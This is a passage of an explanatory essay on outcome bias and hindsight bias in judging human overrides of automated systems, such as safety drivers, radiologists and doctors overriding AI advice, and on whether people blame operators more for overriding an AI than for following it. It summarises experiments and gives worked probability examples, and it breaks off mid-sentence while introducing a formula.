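For most overrides, no one learns what would have happened without the override. Sometimes a later test reveals it, as with the allergy in the antibiotic case. A company may also try to estimate it with counterfactual simulation, which models how the situation would have unfolded from that moment if the override had not occurred. After the Mountain View collision, reviewers at Waymo knew that a motorcyclist had been injured and had a simulation in which the software avoided the crash. Among the gambles, people received the lowest ratings for the same unlucky combination, losing when the safe option would have paid.

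A company that starts simulating its overrides could therefore become better at telling which were necessary or beneficial and, without noticing, worse at telling which were justified.

### Professionals judging their own field

Real reviewers usually know far more about the work they judge than a student knows about bypass surgery, but experiments show that knowing the outcome sways doctors and pilots too.

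van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners to mark trainees in six invented cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because of an undiagnosed clot. The trainee makes the same oversight in both versions.

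On the Dutch scale of 1 to 10, the supervisors gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The lowest passing mark is 6, so luck could decide whether a trainee passed. The supervisors then wrote feedback and marked the cases again, but this did not change the gap.

About 97% of the points in their comments concerned how the trainee had reasoned, and very few mentioned the outcome, so someone checking the comments would not have noticed the problem. But they made more negative points after a bad outcome, an average of 2.35 against 1.80. A written review of an override can likewise discuss only the operator's reasoning and still be harsh because the result was bad.

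The severity of an injury also biases judgments of care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

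Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of ratings of appropriate care by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary increased the share by 28 points. The pattern appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some of this may have been reasonable inference, since a permanent injury could suggest that a problem lasted longer than the case summary made clear. Unlike in the bypass experiment, reviewers did not have the exact risk that the doctor had faced. But real investigators work from incomplete summaries too, and a shift of about 30 points seems large for a guess about missing details.

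These studies compare good results with bad ones, or bad ones with worse, so they cannot show which result moves the rating. A reviewer might be too harsh after an accident, too generous after a success, or both. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, bias, added a group that did not learn the result. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to rate the care in four cases chosen to range from excellent to poor. The table gives the percentage who called the care adequate in three of them:

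| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When the care was good, a bad outcome made the ratings much worse and a good outcome hardly improved them. When the care was poor, almost everyone who didn't know the outcome called it inadequate, so a bad outcome could not lower the rating much, but a good outcome tripled the share who found it adequate. In the fourth case, in which a headache patient received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference.

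Both errors matter for overrides, because reviewers may give an operator too little credit for a reasonable choice that turns out badly and too much for a poor one that turns out well. The headache case suggests that reviewers may be able to recognise very good decisions whatever the outcome, though it is only one case. Hindsight bias may explain part of the effect in the other three cases, because the doctors also thought a bad outcome had been more likely when they knew one had occurred.

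Years of experience did not protect pilots from outcome bias, just as they did not protect the doctors in Plaum and colleagues' study. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Martins, Köbrich, Carstengerdes and Biella with 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. In one of four scenarios, a pilot continues an approach although the radar shows heavy rain ahead. The aircraft either lands safely or meets a downdraft and has to make an escape manoeuvre.

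After a good outcome, the pilots rated the decisions better and less risky, and said they would be more likely to make the same choice. Those with more than 2,000 hours in command were as biased as the others. In an earlier study by Walmsley and Gilbey, described by the British Psychological Society, pilots judged other pilots' decisions about whether to take off much more harshly when the flight ended in a crash, even though the information available before take-off was identical.

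Expertise in investigating accidents may help more than expertise in the work itself. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The participants included members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 patient safety specialists. The researchers varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died.

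Ratings of how responsible the staff were rose modestly, from 2.99 out of 5 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death, though responsibility can mean more than the quality of a decision. Participants also selected more punitive recommendations when the patient died, 67 compared with 42 when the harm was low. The specialists were less affected overall, but ten of the 41 still chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with six after low harm.

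Similar patterns appear outside experiments. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which studied how people adjust their trust in automation, cites a field study that found outcome bias in evaluations of footballers. Aiyer and colleagues cite research showing that basketball coaches often change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it. Field evidence is closer to everyday reviewing, but researchers have less control over what the people involved knew, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect is a bias.

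### Why results influence ratings

Baron and Hershey suggested three explanations. The first is that people overextend a useful rule of thumb, that bad results often come from bad decisions. People may learn this rule by seeing others punished when things go wrong. They then apply it even when they have all the information they need to judge the decision directly.

Their fifth experiment shows how badly the rule can mislead. Students in a decision-making class imagined that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for them both, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. The ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, while the mystery deck had unknown proportions. The classmate tried the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary one.

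Switching made sense after drawing a black card from the mystery deck, because that card suggested the deck had fewer red cards. It made less sense after drawing a red one. The classmate who lost both times had therefore chosen better than the one who won both times. But when the classmate won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate make further choices and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

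This is what we would expect if people followed the rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that they do so consciously. Aiyer and colleagues tested whether the importance people said they gave to outcomes could explain the bias, and found no support for this explanation.

The second explanation is that the result draws attention to some arguments at the expense of others. After a patient dies in surgery, the 8% risk seems a stronger objection than it did before. To test this, Baron and Hershey's second experiment asked 41 students to rate how important the arguments for and against each decision were. When a physician had chosen surgery, the students gave relatively more weight to the arguments in favour of it if it had succeeded.

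The same shift did not appear when the patient had chosen surgery or when the decision was about ordering a test, although outcome bias appeared in both. In the gambling experiment it appeared for obtained results but not for foregone ones. Attention can therefore explain only part of the bias. The Dutch supervisors' feedback fits the attention explanation, since they found more faults after a bad outcome but gave about the same amount of praise. But they may have settled on a low mark first and then looked for reasons.

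The third explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. One of Baron and Hershey's participants wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". In their fourth experiment, students predicted physicians' future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. The predictions were 3.41 points higher after good results, even though other staff had performed the operations. This average excludes students who thought results should count. A belief that some people are lucky could produce this pattern, but so could the rule of thumb, and Baron and Hershey did not test the belief directly.

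Participants might also have doubted that they had all the information, but this probably wasn't the main cause of the bias. The bias was about twice as large in the gambles, where a roulette wheel left little relevant information to withhold, as in the surgery cases rated on the same scale. Aiyer and colleagues found tentative evidence that beliefs about what others would choose also contributed. People who read about a success thought more patients or physicians would have made the same choice, and this accounted for about 15% of the effect in an exploratory analysis.

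The evidence that outcome bias exists is much stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Several causes may operate together, and how much each contributes could differ between a manager reading a crash report and a doctor assessing a trainee.

### When a result is evidence about the decision

It is sometimes rational to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. The result can be evidence of what the operator knew at the time, and so of whether they had good reason to act.

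Suppose a reviewer knows that 80% of a company's overrides are justified. Bad results follow 10% of justified overrides and 30% of unjustified ones. The reviewer then learns that a particular override ended badly, but knows nothing else about it.

Out of 100 overrides, 80 are justified and eight of those end badly. The other 20 are unjustified and six of those end badly. That makes 14 bad results, of which eight followed justified overrides. The probability that this override was justified is therefore:

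(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.14 ≈ 0.57

After a bad result, the reviewer's confidence that the override was justified should fall from 80% to 57%, so it is still more likely justified than not. A good result should raise that confidence by less. Of the 86 overrides that end well, 72 are justified, so the probability rises only to about 84%.

On the same figures, a company that reviews only the overrides that end badly would see 14 cases, six of them (43%) unjustified, compared with 20% of all overrides. It could conclude that its operators are more than twice as unreliable as they are, even if its reviewers judge every case perfectly.

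How much a bad result should lower the reviewer's estimate depends on how much more often unjustified overrides end badly than justified ones. When luck largely determines the result, it is weak evidence about the decision. If bad results followed 12% of unjustified overrides instead of 30%, the probability that the override was justified would fall only from 80% to 77%.

If the reviewer already knows everything relevant that the operator knew, the probability should not move at all. Imagine that the reviewer knows the override carried a 10% risk of a bad result, and is unsure only whether the benefits were worth that risk. A bad result was then 10% likely whether or not the override was justified:

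(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.8

The bypass experiment was meant to create this situation. The students knew the risk and could still reasonably disagree about whether five more years of life without pain were worth it. The patient's death gave them no information about that question.

Most reviews of overrides fall somewhere between these extremes, so it helps to ask what a reviewer can learn from the result. In the pedestrian case, a rear-end collision is about as likely after braking for a shadow as after braking for a pedestrian, if the car behind is equally close. The collision therefore provides no evidence about whether the safety driver had a good reason to brake. It might suggest that the car behind was following too closely and that the safety driver should have noticed. But if the test car's cameras recorded the distance, the reviewer can check it directly and doesn't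 need the collision as evidence of it.

The passenger's neck injury is even weaker evidence about the decision once the reviewer knows how fast the cars were going when they collided, because at that speed an injury might depend on how the passenger happened to be sitting. A reviewer who judges the decision more harshly after learning about the injury is probably showing outcome bias.

Results are more useful when the records are poor or the operator has a reason to mislead the reviewer. If a safety driver claims to have seen a pedestrian but the cameras were off, the reviewer may have little evidence besides the result. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results can be appropriate in such cases, though they suspect that people then give results too much weight.

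Researchers have disagreed about how to separate reasonable inference from bias. Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised other studies of judgment by outcomes for not showing that such judgment was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that if bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must come from a bad decision.

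That inference is logically invalid. But the example with 100 overrides shows that a weaker version is sound. If bad results are more common after unjustified overrides, a bad result makes it more likely that the override was unjustified. It is a mistake to treat the result as proof, or to keep using it as evidence after better information has made it redundant. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That is reasonable for psychologists, but someone deciding whether to discipline an operator has to settle the question.

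The same problem arises when an automated grader scores decisions by their results. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which examines decision-making by language models, argues that such scoring measures decision quality only under strong assumptions. For example, the decision-maker may need the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A safety driver with one second to respond to an unfamiliar situation has no chance to learn those probabilities.

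## Hindsight bias: judging the result as foreseeable

In the bypass experiment, Baron and Hershey stated the risk of death, so the students did not have to estimate it. Reviewers of overrides rarely have such a figure, so they have to estimate how likely the harm was, usually after learning whether it happened.

A result can therefore change a verdict by two routes:

- result → judged probability of harm → verdict
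- result → verdict

Hindsight bias raises a reviewer's estimate of the risk. A reviewer who reads about the rear-end collision comes to think it was likely all along, and concludes that a safety driver who took such a large risk chose badly. That conclusion would be reasonable if the estimate were right. With outcome bias by itself, the reviewer's estimate doesn't change, but they mark the driver down anyway. Both biases lead to the same harsh verdict, so it is hard to tell which one affected a reviewer without asking how likely they think the harm was.

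### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence with an outcome, which was different for each group and false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

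| Ending | Judged probability, no ending given | Judged probability, told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The odds tended to rise most for endings that had seemed unlikely.

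Fischhoff and Beyth accept that some of this rise could be sensible, because a result can be evidence of how likely it was. For example, students who read that the Gurkhas won might have learned something about mountain warfare.

Fischhoff's other two experiments are harder to explain in this way. In the second, students read an ending but had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who did not know it. In the third, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. The third task is close to a reviewer's, because a reviewer has to work out how a situation looked to an operator who could not know how it would end.

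Researchers who repeated Fischhoff's second experiment got mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found a clear effect among 890 people, with an average *d* of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, with a pooled *d* of 0.12 across all comparisons.

Two meta-analyses also found hindsight bias across many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, an effect they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. They found weaker effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so the effect may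 be even smaller for crash files.

### How a result comes to seem foreseeable

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes three levels of the bias: misremembering what one predicted, feeling that the result was inevitable, and feeling that one could have foreseen it. There is still little evidence that these levels are separate, but each could affect a review differently.

Fischhoff and Beyth demonstrated the effect on memory in 1972. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and as lower for events that had not.

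This is a problem when collecting actor information. The safety driver may be the only source for what they were thinking when they braked. But by the time a manager asks, the driver knows about the collision too, and might honestly remember worrying about the car behind.

The feeling of inevitability comes from explaining the result. Roese and Vohs write that people fit events into a causal story, and that a better story produces more hindsight bias. Even a surprising result can seem inevitable if people can explain it well. The result also affects which facts people consider relevant. The account of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that Britain had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An investigator writing a crash timeline has to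 choose among facts in the same way. Roese and Vohs also warn that new technology for visualising data may strengthen the bias, and a vivid animation of a crash could plausibly do so.

Reviewers who see a result as foreseeable feel that they could have predicted it themselves. This feeling is stronger when the result is easy to understand, and when people want to see the world as orderly or to avoid blame. In Roese and Vohs's example, a doctor who has seen a tumour on a recent X-ray testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, where it is invisible to the unaided eye.

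The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment now, but Roese and Vohs point out that it is no basis for judging the earlier doctor. Learning and hindsight bias may even come from the same process. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) found in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* that the bias can appear when people learn facts about similar things, not only about the thing they had judged. An investigator who has read hundreds of crash files might therefore spot hazards well but struggle to imagine how a road looks to someone who has read none.

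### Judging the risk and judging the care

As well as rating the care, the doctors in the study by Plaum and colleagues estimated how likely a bad outcome had been:

| Case | No outcome given | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 6.6% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain | 14.9% | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| Injury | 32.1% | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain | 49.2% | 62.2% | 38.2% |

The doctors' risk estimates measure hindsight bias, and their ratings of the care measure outcome bias. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who knew that the patient had done badly gave risk estimates more than twice as high as those of doctors who didn't know the outcome, and they were about half as likely to call the care adequate. In the headache case, neither the risk estimates nor the ratings changed much.

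The study did not test whether the higher judged risk caused the lower ratings. In the injury case, the outcome may also have affected ratings directly. Doctors who knew the outcome was good judged the risk to be almost the same as doctors who did not know the outcome, but more of them called the care adequate. With only about 60 doctors in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

Good outcomes affected judged risk less than bad ones did. They lowered it noticeably only in the chest pain case, so there is less evidence here that reviewers underestimate a danger when nothing goes wrong.

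### From judged probability to blame

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested how much of the harsher judgment after a bad result comes from people judging that result to have been more probable. In one of their two scenarios, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the flood protection budget on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and two children.

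In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more probable (*d* = 0.66) and agreed more that the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk (0.61). They also blamed her more (0.70) and wanted a more severe punishment (1.18).

Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Once they accounted for negligence and for how much reason the farmer had to expect no flood, the result had no significant remaining effect on blame. For punishment, judged probability and negligence explained only about a third of the effect, and about a quarter in the other scenario, where a driver speeds through a junction. Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They should have known better*, found a similar pattern in judgments of a driver who had an accident.

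So blame seems to depend mostly on the first route and punishment mostly on the second. But mediation analysis cannot prove that one judgment caused another, and participants always answered the probability questions before the blame question. Another experiment provided a better test by holding the probability fixed, with an expert witness putting the chance of a flood at 5%. Participants rated the farmer's negligence about the same whichever ending they read, but a gap in blame remained (0.38). The direct route therefore probably affects blame too, though less than it affects punishment.

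Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both endings, and about 80% gave the two farmers probabilities of a flood within five percentage points of each other. This suggests that most of them didn't see a flood as evidence that a flood had been likely, though it may be reasonable to do so. If they had, they should have given the farmers different probabilities. About half still thought the farmers deserved different punishments.

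Whether an override was justified depends partly on what the operator should have known, so judging it is more like judging negligence than deciding on punishment. When a reviewer decides whether the operator chose well, hindsight bias is probably a greater danger than the direct effect of the result, while the reverse is probably true when a manager decides on the penalty.

### Reading a log backwards

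Suppose a company's test cars show the safety driver an amber alert whenever the software is unsure about an object at the roadside. In one year the cars show 1,000 similar alerts, and the safety drivers leave the system alone every time. The car crashes after two of the alerts, and nothing happens after the other 998.

An investigator starts from one of the crashes, searches the log backwards, and finds that the safety driver ignored an alert four seconds before the impact. The other crash also followed an alert, so alerts preceded 100% of the crashes. But the safety driver needed to know how often an alert leads to a crash, which is 2 times in 1,000, or 0.2%. The investigator may never see the 998 harmless alerts, because no one investigates them.

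Fischhoff compares this kind of backward reasoning to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turns someone starting at the entrance could take. In *Hindsight bias*, part of a later book, Fischhoff partly credits Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor for the idea behind the research. People blamed the naval commander there for missing warnings buried among many irrelevant signals.

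The low rate doesn't by itself excuse the safety drivers. Suppose each takeover does 1 unit of harm, and taking over would have prevented both crashes. If each crash only dents a bumper, doing 300 units of harm, taking over at all 1,000 alerts does 1,000 units of harm and prevents 600. Leaving the system alone was then justified, even the two times the car crashed. If each crash kills a pedestrian, doing 10,000 units of harm, taking over every time prevents 20,000. Leaving the system alone was then the wrong choice at every alert, including the 998 with no crash.

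Hindsight bias encourages reviewers to judge these cases differently depending on how they turned out. After a crash, they may say the safety driver "should have stepped in sooner", but after a harmless alert, they may say there was "plainly no danger". If the alerts looked the same, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

The investigator should check whether the alerts did look the same. If ten of the 1,000 alerts flashed twice and both crashes followed one of those ten, the risk after a double flash was 20%, and a safety driver might have been expected to notice. But two crashes can easily have something in common by chance. If the log records 20 features, each present at random in half of the alerts, about five will be present before both crashes. The investigator therefore also has to check how often any suspicious feature appeared in the harmless alerts.

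The timing of each crash also matters. If the first followed the 600th alert, that safety driver could have known about 599 harmless alerts and no crashes. The reviewer shouldn't apply the full year's figures to a decision made in the middle of it. But the driver shouldn't have assumed that the risk was zero, because even with a true risk of 1 in 200 per alert, there would be about a 5% chance of 599 harmless alerts in a row.

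### How the bias can reverse a verdict

In the pedestrian case, braking was justified because it prevented an expected harm of 10 and caused an expected harm of 5.

A reviewer of the first version knows that the collision happened and that the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. Suppose hindsight bias doubles the judged chance of the collision, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, and halves the judged chance that braking would save the pedestrian, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected harm from braking is now 1 + 8 = 9, and the expected harm it prevents is 5. The reviewer would call the override unjustified without making an arithmetic mistake or giving the injury extra weight. Fischhoff's students were judging much more likely events, so these changes are only an illustration, but a modest error in the probabilities can be enough to reverse the judgment.

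After the uneventful stop, the same bias would make both dangers seem smaller. If the reviewer halves both probabilities, braking causes an expected harm of 3 and prevents an expected harm of 5, so it still looks justified. But a reviewer who decides that the pedestrian was never in any danger will see no benefit in braking, so even the jolt to the passengers would make it look like a mistake.

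## Whether people are blamed more for overriding an AI than for following it

An override leaves a record that the operator disagreed with the AI. If harm follows, critics can point out that the software had recommended something else. An operator who causes the same harm by following bad advice can try to share the blame with whoever supplied it. Researchers have tested whether people blame operators more for overriding, mostly by asking members of the public to act as jurors.

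### A missed brain bleed

Bernstein and colleagues published one of these experiments in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. In one case, a stroke patient's brain was bleeding. The radiologist always made the same mistake, but different participants read different things about the AI:

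| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use one | 56.3% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and they learned that half its flags are false | 48.8% |

Overriding a correct AI flag raised the share of people who found against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points, compared with a radiologist who worked without AI. Agreeing with the AI's mistaken all-clear lowered that share by about six points. The effects were smaller in the other case, in which the radiologist missed a cancer and the patient died.

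The extra blame is not necessarily a bias. The radiologist knew about the AI's flag when deciding but did not know the result, so jurors can fairly take the flag into account. How much it should count depends on how often the flags are right.

If an AI flagged 100 scans and every flag was right, a radiologist who spots nine in ten real bleeds and never reports one that isn't there would clear ten scans, all wrongly. If half the flags were false, the same radiologist would correctly clear 50 scans and wrongly clear five, so a cleared scan would have a 5 in 55 chance of showing a bleed, or about 9%. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Someone who believes this will be certain that clearing a flagged scan is a mistake.

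Telling jurors the error rate corrects that belief, but it doesn't show that the radiologist was right. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make bleeding worse. A 9% chance of a bleed might still be too high to justify giving the drug.

Which error rate the jurors hear also matters. Suppose ten in 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags all ten along with ten healthy scans. It classifies 99% of scans correctly, but half its flags are false. A juror who hears only that the AI is "99% accurate" will probably judge the radiologist more harshly than one who hears that half its flags are false.

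The same research group published a follow-up, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, in Nature Health in March 2026. In it, 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed, which the AI always flagged. Some read that the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag. Others read that the radiologist looked once before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

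The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist did two. Jurors had some reason to think better of the radiologist who did two readings, who took more care and had formed an independent opinion. But the experiment didn't vary these separately, so it can't show whether the extra reading or the independent opinion reduced the blame.

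### The same treatment with different advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. In each scenario, the system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

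In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts commonly leave the verdict to a jury.

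When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans in the repeat experiment rated rejecting its advice as less reasonable than accepting it (4.74 against 5.45). When it recommended the unusual dose, they rated the two choices about the same (5.03 for rejecting and 5.16 for accepting). Both German groups showed the same pattern.

This might suggest that people penalise only some overrides. But a doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual one, and participants may object to the dose. A doctor who rejects the unusual dose gives the standard one, which could cancel out a penalty for overriding. Arranging the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two:

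| Participants | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI overridden | Unusual dose, AI followed | Unusual dose, AI overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Overriding the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points in the original experiment and by 0.42 points in the American repeat, whichever dose the doctor gave. Americans therefore seem to rate doctors lower for overriding an AI even when the doctor gives the usual treatment.

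The German results are less consistent. The doctors clearly penalised overriding only when it led to the unusual dose, while the German public clearly penalised it only when it led to the standard dose. The American penalty was about two-thirds smaller in the repeat than in the original. This may be because public attitudes to AI changed between 2020 and 2023, but the two experiments also recruited people through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently.

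The treatment always caused harm, so the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected it. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants were therefore more forgiving of a doctor who followed wrong advice than of one who rejected correct advice. Both would be errors under the standard measures of appropriate reliance.

### Judges and other contrary evidence

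Experiments about judges have found no reliable penalty for overriding. The legal scholar Surden argued that judges are safer adopting an automated risk score than overriding it, because they can point to the score if a released defendant commits a crime. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this idea on representative samples of Americans in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both first recommend either probation or prison.

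Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. Overriding the algorithm increased blame by about 6% of the scale, which was not significantly different from the increase for following it. In a second study with a new sample, neither following nor overriding the algorithm made a significant difference to blame, so neither study found that following an algorithm protects judges from blame.

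The averages may hide opposite reactions. In the second study, participants who trusted experts more tended to blame the judge more for overriding the algorithm. There was also some evidence that people blamed a judge for following it because they thought the judge had given up the duty to decide. This could help explain why the results for radiologists were different. People may expect judges to use their own judgment about a defendant, but expect radiologists simply to find what is on the scan. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

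Older medical experiments also gave mixed results. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a national sample of American adults a DVD of a malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis. Whether the doctor had used a computerised aid did not affect the verdict. But jurors who found the doctor liable wanted a harsher punishment if the doctor had defied the aid than if the doctor had followed it.

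In *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked 320 students to judge doctors whose decisions had turned out badly. The students blamed doctors who had followed a decision aid less than doctors who had no aid. They blamed doctors who had defied an aid about as much as those who had none, so overriding the aid brought no extra blame.

This distinction matters little for an operator who already has an AI's advice. They can no longer choose to work without it, so the relevant comparison is between blame for following it and blame for overriding it. In the brain bleed experiment, the difference was 23 percentage points.

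The penalty might apply to rejecting any advice, not only an AI system's. Ozer and colleagues found that blame did not differ significantly whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed or defied advice to behave selfishly or generously. When someone had followed advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, by about two to three points, but they did not punish the person any less for following a human than for following an AI. When someone had defied advice to be generous, participants held them equally responsible whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

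### Nobody seems to have tested overrides that end well

These comparisons between overriding an AI and following it include only cases in which harm occurs, so they do not measure outcome bias. They do show whom people blame for the harm, which is the question a malpractice jury faces.

Suppose people rate an operator 5 out of 7 for following the AI and 4 for overriding it when the result is bad. At least two explanations fit:

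| | Followed, good result | Followed, bad result | Overrode, good result | Overrode, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike overriding in general | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| People dislike overrides that fail | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

If people dislike overriding in general, a bad result lowers the operator's rating by one point whether they followed the AI or overrode it. If people dislike only overrides that fail, a bad result lowers the rating by one point after following and two after overriding, so outcome bias is stronger for overrides. The existing experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only bad results, for which both predict the same ratings.

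An experiment would need to vary both the override and the result to tell these explanations apart. No published experiment appears to have done this, though a few come close. In Pezzo and Pezzo's other experiment, 59 students read about a doctor who did or did not use an aid and whose diagnosis was right or wrong. The students gave the doctor who used the aid less credit for a correct diagnosis and less criticism for a wrong one, but the experiment did not test overriding the aid. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues found in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (2021) that failing to consult an available aid did not significantly change a doctor's competence ratings after either a good or a bad result.

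Other experiments compare acting alone with using a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could reward or fine people who had either done a task themselves or delegated it to a machine. People who delegated were blamed less for bad outcomes but got just as much credit for good ones. If the same is true of overrides, leaving the AI in control would be safer for an operator's reputation than taking over. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held an active AI driving assistant much more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one, but held the human driver about as responsible in both cases.

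Participants in the missing experiment might conclude that the AI was wrong if an override ends well and right if it ends badly. The outcome would then change their view of the advice as well as of the operator. Stating the AI's error rate in every version would reduce this problem, as stating the risk of death did in the bypass experiment.

### How expected blame changes decisions

Operators who expect more blame for a failed override may follow advice they think is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Preferences are recommendation-dependent if the recommendation changes how bad a mistake feels, as well as what the operator believes.

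In their main example, a judge must either jail a defendant, which is the safe option, or release them, which is the risky one. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost of *c*₁. Releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear in court has a cost of *c*₂. If the probability of such misconduct is *p*, the expected cost of release is *p* × *c*₂ and the expected cost of jail is (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. The judge should release the defendant when the first is no greater than the second, which means:

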